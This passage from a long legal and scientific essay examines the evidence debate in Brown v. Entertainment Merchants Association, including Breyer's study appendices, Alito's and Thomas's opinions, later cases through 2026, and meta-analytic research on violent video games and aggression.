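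This argument is appealing because judges have to rely on someone else's assessment of the research. Scalia accepted Callahan's opinion that most of the studies had serious flaws, though neither judge was a psychologist. There is some reason to rely instead on the main medical and psychological associations, particularly when elected legislators have reached the same conclusion.

Post expected Breyer, after admitting his lack of expertise, to say that he deferred to the people of California. Breyer mentioned the associations first, and Post objects that he deferred only because of his own reading of the studies and expert opinions. But relying on that evidence makes Breyer's position easier to defend. If judges deferred automatically, a legislature would need only one friendly researcher, and six national associations would be much harder to win over. Breyer's approach partly guards against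 the abuse that worried Scalia, provided that the associations examined the evidence themselves and didn't just repeat the views of a few prominent researchers.

### The two lists of articles

Breyer ended his dissent with two appendices that take up 15 of its 33 pages. The Supreme Court Library had searched PsycINFO, PubMed and other databases for articles that combined terms for video, computer, arcade or online games with terms such as "aggress", "hostil", "desens" and "empathy". Breyer discarded irrelevant results by title or abstract, then listed 115 articles in Appendix A that supported the hypothesis of harm and 34 in Appendix B that rejected or did not support it.

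That is a majority of more than three to one, but the entries are not independent. In 2010 *Psychological Bulletin* published Anderson's meta-analysis, a critical comment by Ferguson and Kilburn, a supportive comment by Huesmann, and a reply to the critics by Bushman, Rothstein and Anderson. Three of these four papers are in Appendix A and one is in Appendix B. Both lists also contain reviews of earlier research, so some experiments probably count more than once.

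A few authors dominate both appendices. Anderson is a named author of at least 21 articles in Appendix A. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and Anderson's most persistent critic, is a named author of 12 of the 34 articles in Appendix B, so the case against harm depended even more on one person.

Breyer did not explain how he sorted the articles into the two lists, and he had no list for mixed results. Some titles raise doubts about the sorting. Appendix A includes an article on "prosocial" games, which reward players for helping others. Appendix B includes "Violent and Nonviolent Video Games Produce Opposing Effects on Aggressive and Prosocial Outcomes", which sounds more like support for the hypothesis than rejection of it. He described all the articles as peer-reviewed, but one of Ferguson's appeared in *Skeptical Inquirer*, a popular magazine.

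The main problem with counting studies, even if they are sorted perfectly, is that a large, careful study gets the same weight as a small, careless one. A count can also mislead if journals prefer to publish positive results. In a 2007 article included in Appendix B, Ferguson argued that this had happened with research on violent games.

Scalia objected that most of this research was outside the record. The companies therefore had no chance to challenge it in the trial court, where Whyte had refused to consider even six expert declarations. Breyer relied on far more untested material than those declarations. But the majority went outside the trial record too. Scalia used the FTC's 2009 report, which did not exist when Whyte ruled in 2007, and took his figure on alcohol sales from an amicus brief. He used them for a narrower point, though, and Breyer cited the same FTC report.

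Of the 115 articles in Appendix A, 62 are from 2006 or later, so the legislators could not have relied on them in 2005. This complicates an argument based on deference. Breyer said the newer research helped to show the "continuing validity" of the legislators' judgment. That seems reasonable, since it would be odd to strike down a law for lack of evidence that had since arrived. Among the articles dated 2005 or earlier, those Breyer counted as supporting harm already outnumbered the others by 53 to 13.

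His best reply to all these criticisms is that he claimed only that the lists suggested "substantial (though controverted) evidence" in support of the associations, not that they settled the science. For that purpose, he had to show only that legislators had a real body of research to rely on if they believed the associations. The 115 articles did not have to be right or to outweigh the other 34. A few duplicates and misfiled articles make little difference to that, since even half of the articles in Appendix A would outnumber those in Appendix B.

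This also answers Scalia's remark that Breyer could not say whether the studies on his side were right. A judge can see that a legislature's view has substantial support without knowing whether it is right. Their real disagreement is over whether substantial support is enough under strict scrutiny, and Scalia reads *Playboy* as requiring more.

Breyer's lists are also less useful on the question that hurt California most, which was whether violent games are more harmful than films or cartoons. He sorted the articles by whether they supported the claim that violent games are harmful, so an article could belong in Appendix A and still give California no reason to single out games.

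## Alito's caution about new technology, and Thomas's view that no proof was needed

Scalia and Breyer disagreed about whether California had enough evidence of harm. Three justices did not answer that question. Alito, joined by Roberts, decided the case on vagueness, and Thomas decided it on the authority of parents.

### A vague definition

A law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Alito thought this especially important for laws about speech, because people who are unsure what a law forbids also avoid some speech that it allows. Under this law, it was mainly the companies responsible for labelling games that faced this uncertainty, since a shop was liable only for selling a labelled game.

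Alito thought the drafters had borrowed the obscenity test but overlooked how violence differs from sex. The modern test, from *Miller v. California* (1973), covers only "hard core" sexual material that a state's law specifically describes. Such material was not common in mainstream entertainment in 1973, so most companies could tell at once that obscenity laws did not apply to them. California's equivalent condition was that a player could kill or maim a human figure. That condition excluded far fewer products, because killing is common even in entertainment that children can easily get.

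Which games the Act covered therefore depended mostly on its other conditions, which relied on what a community regards as "deviant", "morbid" or unsuitable for minors. Alito thought that a long history of obscenity law had produced some shared standards about sex, but he saw no similar agreement about violence. The Act also did not distinguish between small children and 17-year-olds. At oral argument California's lawyer offered to read "minors" as those just short of 18, but Alito answered that the Court had no power to narrow a state's law in that way.

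Breyer found the Act clear enough. The New York law in *Ginsberg* used similar wording, and no justice in 1968 had called it vague. He did not see why "kill" and "maim" should be harder to understand than "nudity", or why Americans should agree more about sex than about violence. In the 1960s, Justice Potter Stewart had offered no definition of obscenity beyond "I know it when I see it". Breyer added that the industry's own reviewers already decided which games were unsuitable for minors.

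Breyer seems right about the wording. The ratings support his case less, because the Act did not refer to them and a company could not assume that it covered all M-rated games and no others. Thomas objected on procedural grounds that neither lower court had ruled on vagueness.

Alito's reasoning would have left California free to try again. He suggested that legislators could cover a narrower class of graphic violence, or decide how much violence was acceptable for each age group. Under Scalia's ruling, a clearer law would also fail unless the state found better evidence.

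### How judges should approach a new technology

Alito then criticised the Supreme Court majority for its confidence. He wrote that judges who apply old principles to a "new and rapidly evolving technology" should make every effort to understand it, and should allow for the possibility that it may have effects on society that become apparent only with time. They should not rush to conclude that the technology is fundamentally the same as something familiar, or to dismiss the judgment of legislators, who may be better placed to assess it. He thought the majority had shown "none of this caution".

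Alito then argued that games differed from older media. The images were already strikingly realistic, and he cited forecasts that they would soon be three-dimensional and that players would wear vests to feel what a character feels. Players could give a character their own face. With the newest controllers, they could swing their own arms to make the character smash a skull with a baseball bat.

Alito contrasted reading the passage in *Crime and Punishment* in which Raskolnikov kills an old pawnbroker with an axe with playing the killer in a video game. The player decides whether to strike, raises an imaginary axe and brings it down, hears the victim cry out and feels blood on his hands. Alito wrote that the two experiences would not be the same for most people. Even the International Game Developers Association, which supported the industry in the case, had described games as "far more concretely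 interactive" than literature.

Scalia conceded that playing a violent game is different in kind from reading, but he said the difference does not affect constitutional protection, because *Mortal Kombat* is speech just as Dante is, though much less edifying. But Alito had claimed that games might affect some children differently from reading, not that games were unprotected.

Scalia is only partly convincing when he answers that the studies of effects already covered this technology. Whyte ruled in 2007, so the studies in the trial record could hardly have covered the motion-controlled and three-dimensional games that Alito described using articles from 2010 and 2011.

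Alito's evidence was thin, however. He relied on product reviews, forecasts and descriptions of repellent games, including one that re-enacted the Columbine school shooting, and he cited no research on whether greater realism makes players more aggressive. His example of an axe murder was partly about games that did not yet exist. A more vivid experience also isn't necessarily more harmful. Anderson's testimony that games and television had effects of about the same size suggests this, at least for older games.

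### What follows from being unsure

Alito wrote that the majority was sure games were not fundamentally different from older media, but that he was unsure. Scalia replied that a judge who is unsure must find that the state has failed strict scrutiny. That reply is valid only if strict scrutiny applies, which Alito had not accepted.

Alito read *Stevens* as deciding only that depictions of animal cruelty were not wholly outside the First Amendment. He thought it left open which test applies to a law that lets adults buy the games and give them to children. He called *Ginsberg*, which applied a lenient test, the Court's "most closely related precedent". Under that test, his conclusion that there was a "reasonable basis" for thinking games were different would have helped California a good deal. So he and Scalia disagreed more about which side should lose when the effects of games are unknown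 than about the games themselves.

Alito never said which test he would choose. This leaves his approach incomplete, because a judge can study a new technology carefully, wait, and still not know what it does to children. The judge then needs a rule about which side wins, and Scalia and Breyer each supplied one.

Alito's most serious objection was that states might never be able to meet the majority's demand for evidence. He predicted that many people would read the decision as forbidding any regulation of children's access to violent games, at least without evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable". He did not explain why, but one clear obstacle is that researchers cannot assign some children to ten years of violent games and others to ten years of peaceful ones, then compare how many assaults each group commits.

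Scalia did not respond to this point. A defender of the majority could say that researchers proved smoking causes lung cancer without ordering anyone to smoke. But smoking multiplies the risk many times over, which makes other explanations implausible. If a medium slightly increases aggression in millions of children, the total harm might be large, but proof of the same quality would be much harder to get.

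### Thomas: no right to bypass parents

Thomas thought the Constitution's words keep the meaning the public gave them when the states ratified them. He concluded that "the freedom of speech" had never included a right to speak to children without going through their parents. *Stevens* had allowed for kinds of unprotected speech that courts had not yet identified, and Thomas thought speech that bypassed parents was one. The Act restricted only sales that bypassed a child's parents and other close relatives, so he concluded that in most cases it did not affect protected speech and that the facial challenge failed.

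Thomas drew his evidence from the history of American childhood. In Puritan Massachusetts, a rebellious son aged 16 or older could in theory be put to death. By the time of the Revolution, readers of John Locke had come to see children as blank slates, which made parents more anxious about what influenced them. Thomas Jefferson told his daughter Martha to report which books she read. An 1831 manual advised that children should read nothing without their mother's knowledge. Courts sent boys home from the army if they had enlisted without a parent's consent.

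Scalia accepted most of this history but denied that it gave the state any power of its own. He said a state might enforce a decision that parents had actually made, for instance by requiring concert promoters to turn away children whose parents had forbidden them to come. But he objected that, on Thomas's view, a state could also make it a crime to admit a 17-year-old to a political rally or a church without a parent's prior consent. Thomas replied that the question was what people understood in 1791, not whether such laws seem sensible now.

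Scalia has the stronger argument, because Thomas cites no founding-era law against selling a child a book. Most of Thomas's evidence is about what families did and what authors advised, and the laws he cites are mainly about wages, marriage and military service. The closest is a colonial Massachusetts rule against entertaining children, in taverns or elsewhere, without their parents' consent.

The history does weaken Scalia's argument from *Snow White*, though. Thomas quotes Samuel Goodrich, a popular nineteenth-century children's author, who complained that fairy tales gave children a taste for "bloodshed and violence". Some Americans objected to such stories long before video games, even if they did not legislate against them.

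If Thomas is right, a state would not need to show that a game, a website or a conversation harms children before requiring a parent's consent to it, and the dispute over Anderson's research would not matter. No other justice joined his dissent, but Nebraska made a similar argument before a federal appeals court in 2026. It argued that speech to children is unprotected unless their parents agree to it, according to MediaPost's *Nebraska Battles Tech Industry Over Social Media Restrictions* (2026).

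### The vote on the evidence

The nine justices took four positions on whether California's evidence of harm was good enough.

| View of the evidence | Justices in 2011 | Still on the Court in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Scalia, Kennedy, Ginsburg, Sotomayor, Kagan | Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Question left open | Alito, Roberts | Alito, Roberts |
| Enough to defer to the legislature | Breyer | None |
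| Irrelevant | Thomas | Thomas |

Scalia's opinion won five votes, a bare majority, so its demand for proof binds every lower court, while Alito's advice about new technology is not binding. If one of the five had preferred to decide the case on vagueness, the Court would still have struck down the Act, but without a binding ruling on how much evidence a state needs. However, Breyer was the only justice who said that California had enough evidence.

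Scalia and Ginsburg have since died, and Kennedy and Breyer have retired. Alito, 76, and Thomas, 78, have resisted pressure from fellow conservatives to step down (Fiallo, 2026, *SCOTUS Justices Rebuff Desperate MAGA Pleas*). Three of the five justices still on the Court declined to join Scalia's opinion. If all three wanted to relax its standard of proof, they would need two of the four newer justices (Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson) for a majority.

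Such an alliance looks doubtful given what the three have done since 2011. Alito has kept to his approach. In 2022, the Court blocked a Texas law on how social media companies moderate posts. Alito dissented, writing that platforms "have transformed the way people communicate", according to the radio station WSON. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), he objected to treating platforms that sort posts by algorithm like newspaper editors, at least without a closer look.

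Roberts has since taken a different view from Alito. He voted to block the Texas law in 2022, and in *Moody* he and Sotomayor joined Kagan's opinion. Kagan reasoned that companies make expressive choices when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that the First Amendment protects those choices as it does an editor's.

Thomas wrote the 2025 decision upholding Texas's age checks for sexual websites. According to the ABA Journal, he said the requirement had "only an incidental effect on protected speech". He relied on the states' established power to keep sexual material from children and did not need his theory from *Brown*. Kagan and Sotomayor dissented.

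### A lower court reads *Brown* narrowly

The most direct recent challenge to *Brown*'s standard of proof came from a lower court. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law requiring children under 16 to get a parent's consent before opening a social media account (*NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, 2026). Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and found that Ohio had met it. He thought Ohio's evidence was stronger than California's in *Brown* because the Surgeon General and other researchers had identified a "potentially significant connection" between social media and serious harms such as depression.

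Some of Ohio's evidence was better. Judge Alice Batchelder described a study that used Facebook's gradual spread from one college to another. The spread resembles an experiment because students at some colleges got the site earlier than others. Facebook's arrival was associated with a 9 per cent rise in depression and a 12 per cent rise in anxiety. But the study covered college students, and the Surgeon General's advisory acknowledged that most of the earlier research was correlational.

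Clay also put less of the burden of proof on the state than Scalia had. He noted that the industry had not produced evidence that other media do the same harm, and he accepted Ohio's causal claim because it seemed "neither novel nor implausible". That phrase comes from a 2000 campaign-finance case in which the Supreme Court applied a milder test than strict scrutiny.

Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, accuses Clay of ignoring *Brown*'s requirement of a "direct causal link". Calvert, who filed a brief on the industry's side in *Brown*, slightly overstates the requirement. Scalia used those words to describe what California admitted it could not show, and did not say that every state must show it. Still, a "potentially significant connection" sounds a lot like the ambiguous proof that Scalia rejected.

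No other judge on the panel shared Clay's view of the evidence. Batchelder voted for Ohio because the industry had not met the requirements for a facial challenge. She doubted that strict scrutiny was appropriate, but she did not reach the question of proof. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, finding that the law failed strict scrutiny under *Brown*. The industry group NetChoice is preparing to ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

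## Was the research as weak as the Court said?

Scalia found that the research did not prove causation, that the effects were small, and that games had about the same effects as cartoons and other media. Psychologists had argued over the first two points for years before the ruling. They have since gathered larger samples and improved their methods, which makes it easier to judge how well he and Breyer read the evidence.

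### What happens in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, a researcher randomly assigns university students to play either a violent or a peaceful game, often for about fifteen minutes. Each student then competes on reaction time against an opponent they are told is in another room, but who is usually fictitious. Whoever reacts more slowly hears a blast of noise, and the student chooses how loud and how long the opponent's blasts will be. If those who played the violent game choose louder or longer blasts on average, the researcher concludes that the game made them more aggressive.

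Hollingdale and Greitemeyer (2014), in *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, measured aggression with chilli sauce instead of noise. They randomly assigned 101 people to play a violent or a neutral game, either online or offline, and then asked them to pour sauce for someone else to eat. Those who had played the violent game poured 16.12 grams on average, and the others poured 9.06.

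Scalia adopted Callahan's complaint that nearly all the research was correlational. That complaint fits the surveys, but not experiments like these, which randomly assign who plays the violent game. If the groups then differ by more than luck can explain, something about the games must have caused the difference.

It is less clear what the experiments show about violence. A violent game may also be harder or more competitive than the peaceful one, and a player who keeps losing may turn up the noise out of frustration.

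Researchers have also scored the noise task in many ways. They can use the loudness of the blasts, their length, or some combination, and they can count every round or only the first. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, cite a finding that more than 125 papers had used the task and had scored it in more than 155 ways. This matters because of how psychologists decide that a result is real. By convention, they call it statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that a game has no effect and a researcher tries five unrelated ways of scoring. There is then a 23 per cent chance that at least one of them gives a significant result. (Real scoring methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower.)

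Even when its results are sound, this task differs greatly from a playground fight. The student has the researcher's permission to make the noise, has good reason to think it is harmless, and need not fear that the opponent will hit back. Someone who turns up the volume under those conditions might never hit anyone. This difference is the experiments' main weakness, so Scalia's mockery of the loud noises was better founded than his complaint about correlation. *Finding the Middle Ground in Violent Video Game Research* (2015) also urges caution in generalising from the laboratory.

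A longer experiment gets somewhat closer to ordinary life. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) assigned adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V* or *The Sims 3* daily for two months, or to play neither. They tested everyone before and after on aggression, empathy and impulsiveness, among many other measures, and found no significant differences between the groups. But fewer than a hundred people took part, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* makes the same point about null results in general, noting that because the typical effect is not large, some studies will find nothing even if the effect is real.

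### The dispute of 2010

The meta-analysis that Breyer quoted, *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010) by Anderson and colleagues, covered 130 studies with more than 130,000 participants, according to Time's *Can violent video games make kids more aggressive?* Anderson's team also analysed a smaller set of studies that met stricter methodological standards. For aggressive behaviour, this set contained 79 results from 21,681 people, according to slides by Anderson. It contained fewer results for the other outcomes, such as 37 for aggressive feelings and 15 for reduced empathy.

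The team found a correlation of about 0.2 between violent games and aggression, with effects in experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies. It is hard to think of one flaw that would affect all three. Experiments can rule out the possibility, which surveys leave open, that aggressive children prefer violent games. Longitudinal studies follow children for months or years, rather than the minutes an experiment lasts. Huesmann, in a supportive comment, thought the new analysis had ended doubts about the link.

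Ferguson and Kilburn disagreed in *Much Ado About Nothing*. They objected that many of the studies measured something far from serious aggression, and that researchers who devise their own measures instead of using a standard one tend to get inflated results. They also thought Anderson's team had gathered a biased sample of unpublished studies. They argued that such flaws had probably inflated the team's final estimate of 0.15, and that even 0.15 was a weak effect.

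Their remaining objection was that the team had relied on raw correlations instead of estimates that adjusted for other influences, such as the child's sex. But a researcher can also adjust for too much. If violent games lead a boy to rougher friends, and the friends lead him into fights, adjusting for his choice of friends removes part of the games' harm from the estimate. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than a raw correlation suggests, but it may be larger than a heavily adjusted one suggests.

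Bushman, Rothstein and Anderson replied in *Much Ado About Something*, defending their selection of studies and their estimates. The two sides switched roles in 2015, when Ferguson published his own meta-analysis and found almost no effect on children's aggression. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015) called his preference for adjusted estimates unjustified. *Methodological and Reporting Errors in Meta-Analytic Reviews Make Other Meta-Analysts Angry* (2015) objected that only one person had coded the studies, so nobody could check whether a second person would have coded them the same way.

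Anderson's methodological standards also left room for judgment. One required the comparison group to play a game without much violence, and *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* points out that researchers differ over what makes a game violent. So in 2010 a judge could find competent psychologists who put the correlation at 0.2 and others who thought it was close to zero.

### The missing experiments

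Publication bias occurs when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing. Suppose twenty laboratories test a game that has no effect on aggression. One gets a statistically significant result by chance and publishes it, while the other nineteen don't publish theirs. Anyone who pools the published work will conclude that the game causes aggression.

Researchers can look for signs of unpublished studies without finding the studies themselves. Results from small studies vary more than results from large ones, but they should overestimate and underestimate the true effect about equally often. If nearly all the small published studies show large effects, some small studies with weak effects probably went unpublished.

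Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder applied several such tests to Anderson's data in 2017. Anderson's team had reported little evidence of the bias, but Hilgard wrote on his blog, Crystal Prison Zone (2017), that he and his colleagues found considerable evidence of it in some sets of experiments. Effects on aggressive behaviour were smaller in larger samples, and suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. The problem looked worst among the experiments that Anderson's team had rated best, because nearly all the non-significant results were missing from that group.

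Anderson's team had estimated the short-term effect on behaviour at 0.21. After correcting for the missing studies, Hilgard's team put it at 0.15 at most and possibly as low as 0.02. One of their methods gave 0.08. A researcher needs about 140 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, and 960 for an effect of 0.08. Four out of five of the supposedly best experiments had fewer than 140 participants.

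Anderson, Bushman and Sven Kepes conceded in their reply that selective publishing had damaged knowledge of the subject. They used other corrections, got estimates closer to the original, and concluded that the field had overstated the effect only modestly. Hilgard doubts that those corrections remove all the bias, but he admits that the estimate depends on which correction a researcher chooses.

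A better remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. This prevents them from quietly changing the scoring later and makes null results harder to bury. By 2020 there were perhaps ten or twelve preregistered studies of violent games, and most had found no effect, according to *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020). Hilgard ran one of these experiments.

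This weakens Breyer's case, because the experiments he cited were his best answer to the complaint about causation, and they now look like the least reliable part of Anderson's evidence. But Hilgard's team did not challenge the surveys or the longitudinal studies. They accepted that the surveys show a correlation, and Hilgard thinks hundreds of hours of play over a year are more likely to affect someone than a single fifteen-minute session.

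### Following children over time

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled only longitudinal studies, 24 in all, with over 17,000 participants whose average ages ranged from 9 to 19. Researchers in each study measured aggression at the start and again between three months and four years later. The outcomes were much closer to what worried California than a blast of noise. According to Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018), they included hitting someone and being sent to the principal's office for fighting, as reported by children, parents, teachers or classmates.

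Prescott and colleagues found that children who played more violent games at the start were slightly more aggressive later than their earlier aggression would predict. The size of this relation was 0.113 in one of their two statistical models, and it fell to about 0.08 with every available adjustment. They found no sign of publication bias. In one model, the relation was strongest among white participants and not significant among Hispanic participants.

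Drummond and colleagues then repeated the analysis with newer studies, using 28 samples that covered about 21,000 young people. Their overall estimate was 0.059, and like Prescott's team, they found no publication bias. The two teams had opposite sympathies (Ferguson was one of the three authors in 2020), but their estimates differ by about 0.02.

They disagree mainly over what explains the number. Drummond's team gave each study up to six points for good practice, such as using a standard measure of aggression, getting independent ratings of how violent the games were, and asking more than one person about the child. The ten samples with three or more points had an average effect of 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. The choice of measure made a particularly large difference. The average was 0.026 when researchers used a standard measure of aggression and 0.113 when they did not. This supports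 what Ferguson and Kilburn said in 2010 about unstandardised measures.

The result for the ten better samples deserves some caution, partly because it came from an exploratory analysis that the team had not preregistered. Ferguson had also long argued for several of the practices that earned points, and he wrote or co-wrote both of the preregistered longitudinal studies. Some of the standard measures are clinical checklists for identifying troubled children, and they may not be sensitive enough to detect a little extra shoving. Still, the comparison is hard to dismiss, because a true effect should not usually shrink when researchers measure it more carefully.

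Drummond and colleagues also tested whether the effects of games build up over the years. If they do, studies with longer gaps between measurements should find larger effects, but those studies found slightly smaller ones. Prescott's team had found some evidence of a build-up, though only in one of its models.

### What a correlation of 0.06 amounts to

If half of all children play violent games and half of all children get into a fight in a given year, the correlation between playing and fighting equals the fight rate among players minus the rate among non-players. The rate is therefore 50 per cent plus half the correlation for players, and 50 per cent minus half the correlation for non-players. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in fighting that is associated with playing.

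| Correlation | Share of variation explained | Players who fight | Non-players who fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.36% | 53% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 60% | 40% |

The bottom row shows roughly the effect Anderson's team reported in 2010, and the top row shows what Drummond's team found ten years later. At 0.06, games account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in fighting. A parent who learned that a child played them could raise the estimated chance of a fight only from 50 to 53 per cent. Ferguson told Scientific American that an effect the size of Prescott's, which also accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation, was essentially meaningless.

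Even a correlation this small can involve many children across a whole country. Suppose there are ten million children and half of them play. A correlation of 0.06 would then mean that 2.65 million players and 2.35 million non-players get into a fight each year. If games cause the whole difference, they lead 300,000 more children to fight each year. Anderson and his colleagues have long argued that a small effect matters when very many people are exposed to its cause. Another researcher told Scientific American that media violence was neither the biggest nor the smallest risk factor for aggression, but was worth attention.

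Both calculations are correct, but neither determines how much 300,000 fights should count against the speech of five million players. They also don't cover serious violence. The studies mostly measured common, fairly mild aggression, and a correlation with shoving may not hold for stabbing.

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele tried to reconcile the meta-analyses in *Finding common ground in meta-analysis "wars" on violent video games* (2019). They looked at how effects varied across the studies in each meta-analysis, not only at whether the average was significant. In their interpretation, all the meta-analyses showed that violent games increase aggression in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by very little. Critics replied in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence* that this approach treats all the meta-analyses as equally sound. Mathur and VanderWeele accepted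 that their analysis did not correct the flaws in the original studies.

A researcher can believe in the effect without supporting California's law. VanderWeele's Human Flourishing Program at Harvard has said that such results "certainly do not imply" restrictions on free speech, but that producers should know about them.

### Whether the small effect is real

Drummond's team argued that a very small correlation may not reflect an effect at all, because many ordinary defects in a study can produce a correlation that small. This is a better argument than saying the effect is too small to matter.

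Suppose that impulsive children are drawn to violent games and also get into more fights, and that impulsiveness has a correlation of 0.25 with each. Even if games have no effect on fighting, the two will have a correlation of about 0.06 (0.25 times 0.25). To produce a correlation of 0.2, impulsiveness would need a correlation of about 0.45 with both, which researchers would be more likely to notice. Such a trait is less likely to explain the results of longitudinal studies, because they adjust for how aggressive each child was at the start, but a trait that affects how children change over the year still could.

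For this reason, Drummond's team had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as no support for a meaningful effect. They acknowledged that this threshold was debatable. One of the journal's reviewers wanted it to be about 0.04, and another wanted about 0.2. Drummond's team also compared a ban based on such weak evidence to restricting potatoes or eyeglasses, which have equally small statistical links with young people's mental health.

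Przybylski and Weinstein tried to design a survey with as few of the defects as possible. They recruited 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, each with a parent or other carer, and a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month, and a coder looked up each game's official European rating. The carers answered the questions about aggressive behaviour, such as whether the child often fought with or bullied other children, so a teenager who exaggerated could not overstate both the gaming and the aggression.

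The raw correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour was 0.078. After adjusting for sex and for how aggressive the teenagers said they generally were, Przybylski and Weinstein got 0.01. They concluded that violent games have no measurable effect on teenagers' aggression.

That is more than their data can support. The margin of error ran from -0.08 to 0.10, which rules out the 0.2 they set out to test but not the 0.08 that Prescott's team had found a few months earlier. They may also have adjusted for too much. If years of violent games make a teenager generally more aggressive, holding general aggressiveness constant hides that harm. And a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the gaming or the aggression came first.

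The study is more convincing about how easily researchers can find the result they want. The teenagers also rated how far they agreed that they spent a lot of time playing video games, and their ratings correlated at 0.25 with aggressive behaviour. Przybylski and Weinstein remark that without a plan fixed in advance, a researcher eager for a positive result could have made this correlation the headline finding.

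### The newest studies

A recent dispute is about a 2024 study of Czech adolescents by David Lacko, Hana Machackova and David Smahel. They questioned the same children every six months for two years, starting at age 11. They mainly tested whether a child who played more violent games than was usual for that child was also more aggressive than usual six months later. This comparison removes the influence of anything about a child that stays the same throughout the study, such as temperament or a difficult home, so it deals with much of the problem of unmeasured causes.

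The Czech team found no consistent sign that games made the children more aggressive or less empathetic. Zhaojun Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data in 2026 and argued that the conclusion was unwarranted. Among other things, they objected to how the team scored exposure. Each child had named up to three games, and the team counted only the most violent.

Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, answered in June by rerunning the analysis with several other scores. Some results changed, but none of the scores consistently supported the theory that games cause aggression, and a few suggested that children became less aggressive after playing more. They say that Teng and Bushman found only one harmful effect within individual children, on empathy, and that it disappeared under a stricter version of the model.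 They also report errors in Teng and Bushman's averages. For example, Teng and Bushman listed an average of 4 for a child whose three games had scores of 2, 4 and 3.

Teng and Bushman's more important objection is that if violent games do their damage before a child is 11, the harm will appear as a lasting difference between children, which this method sets aside. That could be true, but a lasting difference is also what one would expect if aggressive children simply prefer violent games. The objection therefore defends the theory against the Czech data without adding a new reason to believe it. Lacko and colleagues complain that no study could count against the theory's supporters if they can explain increases, decreases and no change at all.

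Other recent work is less discouraging for Anderson's side. *Violent or competitive?* (2025) tested whether adolescents' online aggression comes from violent content or from competition, an old doubt about the experiments. Violence was the main cause, whether it appeared in text, video or a game. That similarity across media hurts California's case, because the state needed games to be different from text and film. *Kill the Enemy*, a review from the same year, still describes the evidence on short-term aggression and dulled emotional responses as mixed.

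### Which judgments have held up

Scalia's finding about the size of the effects has held up better than his others. He called them minuscule when the largest meta-analysis put the correlation at about 0.2. The best estimates for behaviour outside the laboratory are now about 0.06 to 0.08, and perhaps lower in the better studies. He was partly lucky, because most of the research that supports him came later.

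He was right that California had not proved that games cause children to harm anyone, and no state could prove it today. But his reasoning was wrong, because the experiments did test causation. Their faults were small samples, missing null results and outcomes remote from real violence. If he had named those faults, future legislators would have had a much better idea of what evidence to look for.

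The evidence on how games compare with other media has changed little since Anderson testified. The large meta-analyses since then have examined whether violent games have an effect, but not whether it is larger than that of films or cartoons. A state that wanted to single out games would still lack good evidence for doing so.

Ford (2013) similarly concludes in *The Law and Science of Video Game Violence* that the courts as a whole did a mediocre job with the science and tended to be too critical of it. He still agrees with the outcomes, because the First Amendment weighs so heavily against the government.

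Breyer's claim that longitudinal studies link violent games to later aggression has held up best. He had four such studies, and Prescott and colleagues later found the same link on average across 24. His word "causes" has held up less well, as has the statement he quoted from Anderson's team that violent games are a causal risk factor for long-term harm. He was also right that the evidence was substantial and disputed, and it still is. But a legislature relying on that evidence in 2026 would have an effect less than half the size of the one Breyer had reason to believe in.

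## Who should decide between rival experts?

Scalia and Breyer each misread part of the research, and neither had trained as a psychologist, which raises the question of whether they should have assessed such studies at all. A judge faced with rival experts can decide which side has the better evidence, accept the legislature's view, or leave the dispute unresolved and rule against whichever side has the burden of proof.

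### The options in *Brown*

Scalia weighed some of the evidence himself when he criticised the researchers' methods and called the effects minuscule. A judge who reads the studies can notice when a party claims too much for them, as Posner did in the Indianapolis case. But even a careful reader cannot see some flaws, such as the missing experiments that Hilgard's team inferred in 2017.

Breyer deferred to the legislature, though only after checking that it had substantial evidence and the support of professional bodies. Alito leaned the same way in his advice on new technology. Legislators can hold hearings and call witnesses, and voters can remove them for bad decisions. However, Breyer was trusting the judgment of the legislators whose law was under challenge. The bill's easy passage does not guarantee that they had studied the evidence.

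Scalia relied mainly on the burden of proof, which lets a judge rule without knowing which experts are right. But the judge still has to weigh the experts' claims enough to decide whether their disagreement is serious. Almost every scientific claim has some qualified critic. If one critic were enough to make the proof "ambiguous", states would almost never win, because an industry would only have to find that critic.

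The burden of proof sets how likely a harm must be to justify restricting speech, which experts cannot settle. A judge who thinks it nine times worse to restrict speech for nothing than to leave a real harm alone should uphold a law only if the harm is at least 90 per cent likely to be real. At that point, a 10 per cent risk of the worse mistake balances a 90 per cent risk of the lesser one. Psychologists can help to estimate the likelihood, but the figure of nine reflects the judge's view of free speech. Breyer thought the Act restricted speech very little, so his figure would have been lower than Scalia's. They might have disagreed about the Act even if psychologists had agreed on how likely the harm was.

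### Two groups of scientists

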